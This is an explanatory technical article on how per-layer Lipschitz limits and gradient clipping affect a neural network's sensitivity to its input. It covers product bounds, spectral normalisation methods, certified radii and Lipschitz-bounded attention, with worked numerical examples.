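# Layer-specific Lipschitz limits and gradient clipping as controls on a neural network's sensitivity during training

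## Sensitivity, Lipschitz constants and gradient clipping

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for each possible label. A network is sensitive when a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. High sensitivity is a problem in practice because a classifier may switch its label after a change that no person would notice.

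Layer-specific Lipschitz limits and gradient clipping both act during training, but on different quantities. A Lipschitz limit caps the factor by which a layer can amplify a change in its input, while gradient clipping caps the size of the updates to the network's parameters. Much of the confusion about the two controls comes from the word "gradient", which is used for both quantities.

### Layers, weights and gradient steps

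A typical neural network is a sequence of layers, where the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. A common activation is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of every W and b are the network's parameters, which are often all called "weights" for short.

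Training adjusts the weights by means of a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples. The parameter gradient, g, is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a little the other way:

w_new = w − η × g

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing g over all the data would be slow, so each step uses a small random batch of examples. This makes g noisy and occasionally very large.

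### How far a function can stretch a change

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K × ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. K is therefore the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function with K below 1 is a contraction: it brings any two inputs closer together.

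Some functions have no global Lipschitz constant. The slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, so no single K covers all inputs. Between −3 and 3, though, the slope is never steeper than 6, so 6 is the Lipschitz constant on that interval. A local Lipschitz constant like this one covers only inputs near a given point. Standard self-attention, the operation at the centre of transformer language models, also has local constants but no global one, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain in their 2026 survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

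For a function with many inputs and outputs, the input Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that input. Near a given point, the change in the output is approximately the Jacobian times the change in the input. The Jacobian's spectral norm, its largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector, so it limits how large the output change can be for an input change of a given size. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches 3 units from its center in one direction and 1 unit in the other, so its singular values are 3 and 1 and its spectral norm is 3.

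A network's local sensitivity at a point is the spectral norm of its input Jacobian there. For a network that accepts any list of numbers as input, the global Lipschitz constant is the highest local sensitivity at any input, including inputs unlike the data. An image network can therefore have low local sensitivity at every real photograph and still have a large global constant.

### The product bound

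A single layer is easy to analyse. Adding b shifts all outputs equally and stretches nothing, so the Lipschitz constant of the linear part is the spectral norm of W. Activations contribute a constant of their own: 1 for ReLU and for the S-shaped function tanh, and 1/4 for the sigmoid, by the calculations of Luo and colleagues. When one function feeds another, the stretch factors at worst multiply. A network whose activations have constant 1 therefore satisfies

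Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_L)

where σ is the spectral norm and L the number of layers. This is the product bound.

In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) bound a ReLU network's sensitivity by the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms. They use the fact that the network is linear in a small neighbourhood of almost any input x. Near x, each ReLU either passes its value through or blocks it, so each activation step acts as a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros, and the whole network acts as the matrix product D_L W_L … D₁ W₁. No D can lengthen a vector, so only the weight matrices can amplify a small change in x, each by at most its spectral norm. The bound can be loose because the D matrices can shorten vectors.

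Suppose a network has two layers, each with two inputs, two outputs and no bias, and a ReLU after the first layer. The weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are diagonal, with entries (3, 1) and (1, 2). Their spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 6.

The input (1, 1) gives (3, 1) after the first layer and (3, 2) after the second. Raising the first input by 0.1 gives an output of (3.3, 2), a change of 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 gives (3, 2.2), a change of 0.2. No small change at this point grows by more than a factor of 3. The factor is no larger for inputs with negative entries, because ReLU sets one or both channels to zero. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 3, half the bound.

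The gap arises because the first layer stretches most along one direction and the second layer along another. Swapping the diagonal entries of W₂ to 2 and 1 lines up these directions, so the true constant becomes 6 and the bound is exact. In a real network, this alignment can't be checked by inspection, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every network. The product bound is popular because it takes little compute and is always valid. It also suggests the first of the two controls, the layer limit, which is a cap on one layer's Lipschitz constant that is either fixed in advance or learned. Capping every layer caps the product.

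### Two different gradients

The smallest network has one weight and no activation, so f(x) = wx. We train it on examples of the rule y = 100x, with half the squared error as the loss. For one example the loss is ½(wx − 100x)², and two derivatives matter here.

The derivative of the output with respect to the input is w. This is the input Jacobian, which here is a single number, and its absolute value is the network's sensitivity.

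The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is (w − 100)x². This is the parameter gradient, the quantity that drives training.

Training starts at w = 0 with x = 1. The parameter gradient is −100, its largest magnitude during training, and the sensitivity is 0 because the network ignores its input. Training then raises w to 100, where the parameter gradient is 0 and the sensitivity is 100. An engineer can infer from a vanishing parameter gradient that training has settled, but not how strongly the finished network reacts to its input.

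A third derivative, that of the loss with respect to the input, can also be confused with the output's sensitivity. With the target y held fixed, it equals (wx − y)w, which is also 0 when the fit is perfect, even though the output still changes by 100 units for each unit of input. A lemma in *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) bounds the norm of this derivative by k times the norm of the parameter gradient, where k depends on the first layer's weights and the batch of inputs. In the one-weight model, k is |w|/|x| and the two sides of the bound are equal. Both sides are 0 at the perfect fit, and the lemma bounds only the loss's sensitivity to the input, not the output's.

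*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, across networks trained with different step sizes and batch sizes, including a 14-layer image network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights was in most cases strongly correlated with its gradient with respect to the inputs. This result needs care when applied to clipping, which acts on the gradient of the loss rather than the output. For squared error, the loss gradient is the output's gradient multiplied by the remaining error, so it shrinks towards zero as the fit improves, whatever the output's gradient does.

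### Gradient clipping

Clipping replaces the parameter gradient g, before the step, with

g × min(1, threshold / ‖g‖)

Gradient clipping leaves a gradient unchanged if it is shorter than a set threshold. It shrinks a longer gradient to the threshold's length but keeps its direction, a property that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) singles out. With a threshold of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (Yukhimchuk, Kolar and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in this form and describes it as a standard tool in current training.

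In the one-weight model, with x = 1, a step size of 0.1 and a start at w = 0, unclipped training passes w = 99 after 44 steps. With a clipping threshold of 1, each step moves w by 0.1, so w takes 990 steps to reach 99. Both runs then settle at w = 100, with a sensitivity of 100.

Global clipping computes one gradient norm over all the network's weights and scales every gradient by the same factor. Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own norm and threshold. Suppose one layer's gradient has norm 10 and another's has norm 0.1. Global clipping at 1 divides both by about 10, so the second layer's norm drops to 0.01 and that layer almost stops learning. Per-layer clipping at 1 cuts the first norm to 1 and leaves the second at 0.1. In *AGGC*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) call the shrinking of the second layer's gradient under global clipping a "spill-over" and propose a separate, moving threshold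 for each type of component in a language model. With separate thresholds, however, the combined update no longer points along the original gradient.

Clipping groups of layers separately also allows the combined gradient norm to exceed each group's threshold. *Agora* (2026) split a language model of about 8 billion parameters into seven groups of layers on machines that communicated over the internet. Computing a global norm would have forced every group to wait for the others at each step, so the engineers clipped each group separately. A threshold of 1 for each group would let the combined norm reach √7, or about 2.6. They used 1/√7, about 0.38, for six of the groups and twice that for the last, whose gradients were consistently larger.

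Other versions apply the formula to different quantities. In training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example, the per-layer algorithm in *FlashDP* (2025) clips each example's gradient separately in each layer and then adds random noise to the average. Yukhimchuk and colleagues clip the singular values of each layer's gradient matrix, which they call spectral clipping. Unlike a limit on the spectral norm of the weights, spectral clipping bounds only how far one step can move a weight matrix, so the matrix can still grow over many steps.

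### Where the controls came from

Clipping began as a fix for a training failure in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights to their own previous state at every step. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012; conference version 2013) analysed why training these networks so often failed. The parameter gradient contains a product of Jacobians, one for each time step between an earlier state and the later state it affects. In the simplest case, the state is multiplied by w at each step, so after t steps it equals wᵗ times its starting value, and its derivative with respect to w is t × wᵗ⁻¹ times that value. Over 50 steps from a start of 1, w = 1.1 gives a derivative of about 5,300, an exploding gradient, while w = 0.9 gives about 0.29, a vanishing gradient.

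"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" describes exploding gradients as a steep wall in the loss surface. An ordinary step taken at the wall throws the weights far away and can undo earlier progress, while a shortened step keeps them close by, where training can continue. Mikolov had already capped each entry of the gradient separately. The paper instead rescales the whole vector, which guarantees that the step still points downhill on the current batch.

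In the same paper, Pascanu and colleagues consider penalising the recurrent weights, which can keep the repeated product from growing. They object that information fed into such a network then dies out exponentially fast, so the network cannot hold a long memory. Clipping avoids that loss because it leaves the factors of the product alone and shortens only the resulting step. In predicting the next character of English text, clipping cut the training error from 1.46 to 1.34 bits per character and the test error from 1.50 to 1.42. Because both fell, they concluded that clipping "solves an optimization issue and does not act as a regularizer", meaning that it does not work by restraining the model on its training data so that it does better on new data.

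Methods for controlling the weights' spectral norms came later and had other aims. Yoshida and Miyato wanted networks to perform better on unseen data. They hypothesised that high sensitivity to changes in the input harms test performance, whereas earlier work had studied how the loss responds to changes in the parameters. Their spectral norm regularisation adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. This discourages large norms but does not cap them.

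*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that limits the Lipschitz constant of each layer in the discriminator. In a generative adversarial network, a generator that produces images is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's derivative with respect to its input can grow without bound, which makes training unstable. Spectral normalisation divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm. Every factor in the product bound then equals 1, so the whole discriminator has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

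This history doesn't settle how the controls affect sensitivity in a trained network. Sensitivity also has to be measured carefully, because a control can change one measure without changing another. In the two-layer example, lowering the 2 in the second matrix to 1 halves the product bound from 6 to 3, but the true Lipschitz constant stays at 3. Luo and colleagues consider how the Lipschitz constant changes during training to be still an open problem. For both layer limits and clipping, evidence is needed to determine whether the control lowers sensitivity, by how much, and how much it harms accuracy and the stability of training.

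## What limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant guarantee

A layer limit controls a network's sensitivity by way of the product bound, so it guarantees only what that bound guarantees. The bound has a short proof. Suppose one layer f has Lipschitz constant K_f and the next layer g has constant K_g. For any inputs u and v,

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ K_g × ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K_g × K_f × ‖u − v‖

The first inequality is the definition of K_g applied to the points f(u) and f(v), and the second is the definition of K_f. The pair of layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_g × K_f. The same argument extends to any depth by treating the pair as a single layer, adding a third, and so on.

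Because the layers' constants multiply, small departures from 1 compound quickly with depth. Ten layers with a limit of 1.2 each give a bound of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Ten layers at 0.8 give about 0.11, so the whole network is a contraction that maps two inputs at distance 1 to outputs at most 0.11 apart. At fifty layers, the same limits give bounds of about 9,100 and 0.000014.

Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. If a block has constant 1, then x + block(x) has a bound of 2, and ten such blocks in sequence have a bound of 1,024. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, avoid this growth by using a weighted average, (1 − 1/N) × x + (1/N) × block(x), where N is the number of layers.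 The average has a constant of at most 1 whenever the block does.

Low limits also weaken the gradients that train the early layers. Backpropagation computes an early layer's parameter gradient by starting from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and multiplying it by the transposed Jacobian of each later layer in turn. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8 also multiplies the norm of the gradient passing back through it by at most 0.8. After ten such layers, at most 0.11 of the original norm is left. Pascanu and colleagues found the same vanishing gradient problem in recurrent networks, but here the engineer causes it by choosing low limits.

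### Why the bound can be loose

The bound in the earlier two-layer example was loose because the layers stretched most along different directions. *Stability-Constrained Approximation in Spline KANs* (Tankman, 2026), a paper on networks with an adjustable curve on every connection, gives an extreme case. One layer maps (x, y) to (x + Ky, y), and the next maps (x, y) to (x − Ky, y). Together they return the original pair, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1 for any K.

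Tankman measures the size of a change by its largest entry. The first layer turns an input change of (1, 1) into (1 + K, 1), so its constant is 1 + K. The second layer has the same constant, reached with a change of (1, −1). The product bound is therefore (1 + K)², which is 100 for K = 9, even though the two layers together leave their input unchanged. In Euclidean distance, for the same K, each layer's constant is about 9.1 and the bound is about 83.

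Limiting each layer is therefore different from limiting the whole function. A limit of 2 on each layer would rule out this pair for any K above 1, although the pair is harmless as a whole.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of looseness. Activations can block a signal completely. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the bound from x to z is one million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0. Biases also affect the true constant, although they don't appear in the bound. The function sin(x + a) + sin(x + b) has a bound of 2 whatever a and b are. If both are 0, the function is 2 sin(x), whose steepest slope is 2, so the bound is exact. If a = 0 and b = π, the two sine waves cancel and the true constant is 0.

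A third cause of looseness is specific to ReLU and similar activations. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged. But such rescaling changes the spectral norms of the two weight matrices and can make their product arbitrarily large. Some of the looseness in a trained network comes from this, and a suitable rescaling removes it. For a three-layer ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues computed a product bound of 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling took 31 seconds and lowered the bound to 21.94. A more elaborate method, which uses the bounds of 0 and 1 on a ReLU's slope, took almost five minutes and gave 17.88.

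The gap in that small network is modest, but Kuang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the product bound was too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. Those networks had not been trained to keep the product small. Kuang and colleagues argue that penalising the product during training tightens the bound, because a large network can usually lower the product while computing almost the same function. They prove a version of this for the simplified case of a stack of layers without activations that together return their input unchanged. In that case, the bound is lowest, and also exact, if and only if every weight matrix stretches all directions equally. This is a reason to expect a tighter bound in networks trained under a limit, though the proof does not cover networks with activations.

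### Splitting one budget across the layers

An engineer usually wants to limit the whole network's Lipschitz constant, for example to 10, and has to decide how to divide that limit among the layers. The product bound is the same for any layer limits that multiply to 10. Ten layers could each have a limit of about 1.26, or nine could have a limit of 1 and the last a limit of 10.

In a plain ReLU network, moving a factor from one layer's Lipschitz limit to another's does not change which functions the network can compute, provided that the biases are rescaled to match. With tanh activations, the same move does change them, because a tanh layer is almost linear when its inputs are very small.

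How the total Lipschitz budget is split between layers also affects training, even when the function stays the same. For example, f(x) = w₂w₁x has two layers with one weight each, and a total budget of 1 allows w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. The derivative of the output is then 10x with respect to w₁ and 0.1x with respect to w₂, so the smaller weight's gradient is 100 times as large. A step size that suits w₂ is far too large for w₁. If both weights are 1, the gradients are equal and the same step size suits both.

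Tankman works out how evenly a given network's stretching can be spread across its layers by changing the units of the hidden numbers. A simple approach starts at the input and rescales each hidden layer's outputs in turn so that its constant is 1. In the example of two layers that undo each other, with K = 9, the first hidden number is x + 9y, so dividing it by 10 gives the first layer a constant of 1. The second layer must then multiply that number by 10 before subtracting 9y, so its constant is 19. The last layer takes on all the accumulated scale because its outputs have fixed units.

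Tankman's theorem gives the smallest Lipschitz constant that all layers can share after rescaling. The calculation takes the absolute value of every entry in the layers' matrices, multiplies the matrices, and takes the L-th root of the largest row sum, where L is the number of layers. In the example, the largest row sum is 1 + 2K = 19, so the lowest constant the two layers can share is √19, or about 4.4. The product of the layer constants is then 19, down from 100 but still far above the network's true constant of 1. Rescaling can't close the remaining gap because the two layers cancel through opposite signs, while the layer constants depend only on absolute values.

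For deep networks, Tankman uses a limit of 1 + c/L on each layer, where L is the number of layers. The product of these limits never exceeds e^c, however many layers there are. With c = 1, the bound is therefore always below 2.72. Ten layers at 1.1 give 2.59, and a hundred layers at 1.01 give 2.70.

### Ways of enforcing a limit

Training changes the weights at every step, so a layer's limit has to be enforced throughout training. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how they change the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along separate directions. For example, suppose a layer with a limit of 2 has singular values of 2.1, 2.05 and 1 after an update.

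Weight decay is the oldest method and shrinks the whole matrix by a small fraction at each step, W → (1 − λη)W, where λ is the decay strength and η the step size. On its own it doesn't guarantee a limit on the matrix's norm, because a large enough update can outweigh the shrinkage. But if every update has a spectral norm of at most η, each step can add at most η to the matrix's spectral norm, while decay removes λη times the current norm. The two balance when the norm is 1/λ, so a norm that starts below 1/λ stays below it.

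Muon, a recent optimizer, bounds the spectral norm of each update by replacing the gradient matrix with one whose singular values are all close to 1, then multiplying by the step size. Newhouse and colleagues keep those singular values from exceeding 1 because the guarantee depends on it. Adam, a more widely used optimizer that rescales each gradient entry separately, does not bound the spectral norm in this way.

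Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm penalty acts only on the largest singular value. If the loss favors a larger norm, the norm settles where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel.

Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix W by its spectral norm, so multiplying the result by 2 gives a limit of 2. Computing the norm exactly at every step is slow, so the usual method is to estimate it by power iteration. This starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Multiplying this vector by W gives a new vector whose length is the estimate of the norm.

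This estimate approaches the true value from below, because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 beyond the spectral norm. For the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and a starting vector of (0.6, 0.8), the estimates are 1.97, 2.97 and 2.9996. If an engineer stopped at 1.97 and divided by it, the layer would seem to have a constant of 1, but its true constant would be 1.52. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that stopping early in this way breaks the guarantee. They point to Gram iteration, which works on the matrix instead of a vector and approaches the norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and repeats the calculation on the matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Here, its estimates are 3.16, 3.01 and 3.0001.

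Spectral normalisation shrinks every singular value by the same factor, including those that were already small. Projection after each update computes all the singular values, lowers only those above the limit to the limit, and rebuilds the matrix. The result meets the limit exactly, but the full calculation is slow on training hardware. Newhouse and colleagues approximate this projection using only matrix multiplications and call their method the spectral hard cap. Its approximation error is fixed, so errors can build up late in training, when the updates become very small.

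Their spectral soft cap avoids this problem by adjusting its strength to the step size. It passes every singular value σ through two polynomials, first σ − ασ³ and then σ + ασ³. Small values hardly change, because σ³ is tiny when σ is small. In the worst case, a singular value at the limit rises by a full step. The smallest α that brings it back to the limit comes from solving a fourth-degree equation. For a limit of 2 and a step of 0.1, α is about 0.031. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, with α chosen this way, a layer that starts within the limit stays within it under Muon, but they give no such proof for Adam.

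The spectral hammer is an alternative meant for Adam. It sets the largest singular value to the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. This works if an update mostly raises one singular value at a time, which is closer to how Adam behaves. If several rise together, the hammer lowers only one of them. In a small image classifier trained with Muon, the hidden weights under the hammer went above their target, while those under spectral normalisation and the two caps stayed at or below it.

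| Method | Singular values 2.1, 2.05 and 1 become | Guarantees a limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 5% | 1.995, 1.95, 0.95 | Only if the updates are bounded |
| 5% pull on the top singular value | 1.995, 2.05, 1 | No |
| Spectral normalisation | 2, 1.95, 0.95 | Yes, unless the norm estimate is too low |
| Exact projection | 2, 2, 1 | Yes |
| Spectral soft cap | 2, 1.96, 0.997 | Yes, with bounded updates |
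| Spectral hammer | 2, 2.05, 1 | No |

### Orthogonal layers

Some methods fix all the singular values at 1 instead of capping them. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal, meaning its transpose is its inverse. It preserves the length of every vector it multiplies, so the layer neither amplifies nor shrinks a change in its input, and the gradient keeps its full size as it passes back through the layer. This avoids the weak gradients that come with low limits, but the layer can't damp directions in its input that are only noise.

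A penalty on the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but the classification loss also changes the weights, so they end up only approximately orthogonal. Other methods build an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. One computes A = θ − θᵀ from any square matrix θ and then takes the matrix exponential of A, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ..., which is always orthogonal. For a 2×2 matrix, A contains a single free number a, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a, so ordinary training can change a freely and the layer remains a rotation. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, gives an orthogonal matrix from the same A with one matrix inverse, though Luo and colleagues note that it can't produce every orthogonal matrix.

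Brau and colleagues also describe almost-orthogonal layers, which rescale each column of θ by an easily computed factor. The rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 for every θ, without iteration, but some of its singular values may be well below 1. Other methods change the optimizer so that every step stays within the set of orthogonal matrices. All of these methods except the penalty guarantee the limit up to rounding and truncation errors.

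### Learned constants for each layer

Training can set each layer's share of the budget, so the split need not be fixed in advance. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (Moore, Lee and Chen, 2026) does this for networks that predict how a four-legged robot will move. It builds on an earlier design by Liu and colleagues in which each layer has its own learned limit c. If the absolute values in a row of the weight matrix add up to more than c, the layer scales the row down so that they add up to c. With c = 2, the row (3, −1) becomes (1.5, −0.5). Moore and colleagues measure the size of a change by its largest absolute entry, so this step guarantees that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most c.

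The limit on the product of all the layers' constants is less secure. The loss includes a penalty that grows with this product once it exceeds a budget, but training can still exceed the budget if doing so reduces the prediction error by enough. Learned limits therefore guarantee only the product of the final constants, which an engineer can calculate after training but does not know beforehand.

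Each layer's constant c must stay positive, so training adjusts an unconstrained number θ for each layer and computes c from it. Liu and colleagues used the softplus function, c = ln(1 + e^θ). Moore and colleagues show that the penalty then disproportionately shrinks constants that are already small. The derivative of the logarithm of the product with respect to one layer's θ is (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is about 0.95 when c = 0.1 and 0.1 when c = 10. A gradient step on the penalty changes θ in proportion to this derivative, and the resulting relative change in c is proportional to it again. In relative terms, the penalty therefore shrinks a constant of 0.1 about 90 times as fast as a constant of 10, which makes the imbalance worse.

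With c = e^θ, the derivative is 1 for every layer, so the penalty shrinks all the constants by the same percentage.

Moore and colleagues note that this analysis considers only the penalty, and that it identifies a way training can fail without proving that it will. Their experiments fit the analysis. On three small test problems, the input layer's constant under softplus fell below 0.03 while those of the other layers stayed roughly between 1 and 10, and the training error stopped improving at about the time the collapse began. Under the exponential version, the constants shrank together. An overall limit therefore doesn't prevent a bad split among the layers. A network whose first layer passes on at most 3% of any change in its input is hard to train, even if later layers amplify what is left.

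### The certified radius

A known Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee about a classifier's individual answers. The network scores each label and chooses the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and an input change can alter the answer only if it closes that gap.

Suppose the network has constant K and the input changes by a distance r. The list of scores then moves by at most K × r in Euclidean distance. The gap between two scores changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If each moves by s, the list moves by √2 × s while the gap shrinks by 2s, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 times the distance the list moves. The answer therefore can't change as long as √2 × K × r is less than the margin. This gives

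certified radius = margin / (√2 × K)

Scores of 2.1 and 0.7 give a margin of 1.4. The certified radius is then about 0.99 if K is 1, and 0.16 if K is 6.2, the product bound for ten layers with a limit of 1.2 each. A loose product bound gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid. Underestimating K makes the radius invalid because it comes out too large, by a factor of 1.52 if the power-iteration estimate of 1.97 replaces the true 3.

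A large margin alone doesn't guarantee that a classifier will withstand small changes to its input. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, so by the formula its Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network with a constant of at most 1 has a far smaller margin on the same photograph but a certified radius of about 0.24.

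Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network and no search for attacks. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong about a photograph can get a certificate too. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues report that other researchers found exploitable flaws in a program that issues such certificates. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than the certified percentage allows.

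### Output scale and the loss

A limit of 1 on the whole network's Lipschitz constant allows every pattern of answers that a limit of 20 allows, because dividing all of a classifier's scores by 20 divides its constant by 20 without changing its answers. The margins also shrink by a factor of 20, so the certified radii stay the same. Newhouse and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Béthune and colleagues, *Pay attention to your loss*, with the observation that any classifier with a known constant can be converted into one with a constant of 1.

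The scale of the scores does matter in training, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on it. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and then penalises a low probability for the correct label. With two labels and a gap of 10 in favour of the correct one, the loss is about 0.00005. Dividing the scores by 20 reduces the gap to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47, although the answer is the same and equally robust. A network without a limit can reduce its loss by scaling its scores up, but a limit of 1 prevents this. The loss therefore stays high even on examples that the network classifies correctly, and training keeps adjusting the weights to widen their margins.

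Engineers deal with this by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the loss. At a temperature of 0.05, a gap of 0.5 between scores becomes a gap of 10. Training a network with a limit of 1 at this temperature is much the same problem as training one with a limit of 20 and no temperature. Comparing two limits therefore means little without also comparing the temperatures.

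Some losses also subtract an offset from the correct label's score, often √2 × K × r for a target radius r, so that an example contributes little to the loss only once its certified radius is well above r. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures help certify more examples at large radii but reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Attention

The product bound requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and ordinary attention does not have one. Attention is how a transformer combines the elements of a sequence, called tokens. Each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights are a softmax over the dot products between that token, which acts as the query, and each token in the sequence.

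Dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs, because it multiplies inputs by each other. The softmax it uses has a constant of only 1/2, as Luo and colleagues show. If a sequence has three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and all the weight matrices equal 1, the first token's dot products are all 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the first token's output is 0. If the first token is then raised to a tiny number δ, its weight on s rises slightly, its weight on −s falls slightly, and its output becomes about δ × (1 + 2s²)/3. The output change is about 67 times the input change if s is 10 and about 6,700 times if s is 100, and this factor grows without limit as s increases.

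Self-attention has a Lipschitz constant if its tokens have a maximum size. To use this fact, Newhouse and colleagues divide the dot products by d, the number of entries in a token, instead of the standard √d. They also multiply the attention output by 1/3, because the same input enters three times, as queries, keys and values. The operation then has a constant of at most 1 as long as the typical size of a token's entries is at most 1. They also remove layer normalisation, which rescales each token and can amplify a change without limit when the token's entries are nearly equal. In their experiments, good performance required larger tokens, and the bound then grew with depth again.

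Earlier attempts replaced the dot product with the squared distance between tokens. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse for longer sequences. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use a layer that subtracts a small multiple η of the weighted average from the query, instead of returning the average itself. In the single-number case, the slope of the weighted average is the variance of the tokens under the softmax weights, which grew with s² in the three-token example. The new layer's slope is therefore 1 − η × variance. The variance lies between 0 and the largest squared token, so the slope stays between −1 and 1 as long as η is at most 2 divided by that square. If the tokens are 10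 and −10 and the query is 0, the variance is 100 and η can be at most 0.02.

This guarantee applies to changes in the query while the rest of the sequence stays fixed. For changes in the rest of the sequence, the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on how large the tokens can be.

### What a limited network can still represent

Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant can exclude networks whose overall constant is small enough. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights of (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. If each layer's constant must be at most 1, the same construction can produce at most |x|/2.

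Other designs recover the lost half. GroupSort is an activation that sorts its inputs in small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it leaves the norm of its input unchanged. A first layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger number first, and a second layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Both layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The residual layer x + 2 × ReLU(−x) also equals |x|, and it belongs to a family of residual layers proven to have a constant of at most 1.

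These examples are special cases of general results. Brau and colleagues report that GroupSort networks with Lipschitz-limited layers can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Their proof measures changes by their largest entry, so it does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. On a bounded set of inputs, residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any single-output function whose constant is also at most 1.

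Furuya and colleagues extend the residual result to transformers. They consider functions of a query and a context (the tokens the query attends to) on a bounded set of inputs, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the query and at most a chosen number C in the context. They prove that a transformer built from their attention layers and residual ReLU layers can approximate any such function to any desired accuracy while staying within the same two limits, regardless of sequence length.

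The theorem leaves out much of what an engineer would need. It covers only networks that output a single number, while classifiers and language models output many. The proof relies on taking the larger of two outputs, which has no obvious equivalent for lists of numbers. The largest safe step η in each attention layer depends on the range of tokens that reach it, which is hard to estimate. The theorem proves that a suitable transformer exists, but it doesn't show how large that transformer would have to be or that gradient training would find it.

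## What gradient clipping guarantees about sensitivity

Gradient clipping limits how far one training step can move a weight matrix, so it also bounds the matrix's spectral norm after many steps. Through the product bound, this also limits the network's sensitivity. However, the limit on sensitivity grows with every training step and holds only for some optimizers.

### How fast a layer's norm can grow

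In plain gradient descent, a step changes a weight matrix from W to W − ηG, where G is the layer's clipped gradient and η is the step size. Clipping keeps the length of G, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, at or below the threshold c. A matrix's spectral norm never exceeds this length, and the spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms. Therefore

σ(W − ηG) ≤ σ(W) + η × σ(G) ≤ σ(W) + η × c

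With learning rate η and clipping threshold c, each step can raise the layer's spectral norm by at most ηc, so after T steps the norm is at most its starting value plus ηcT. Clipping therefore limits how fast the norm can grow but not how large it can eventually become.

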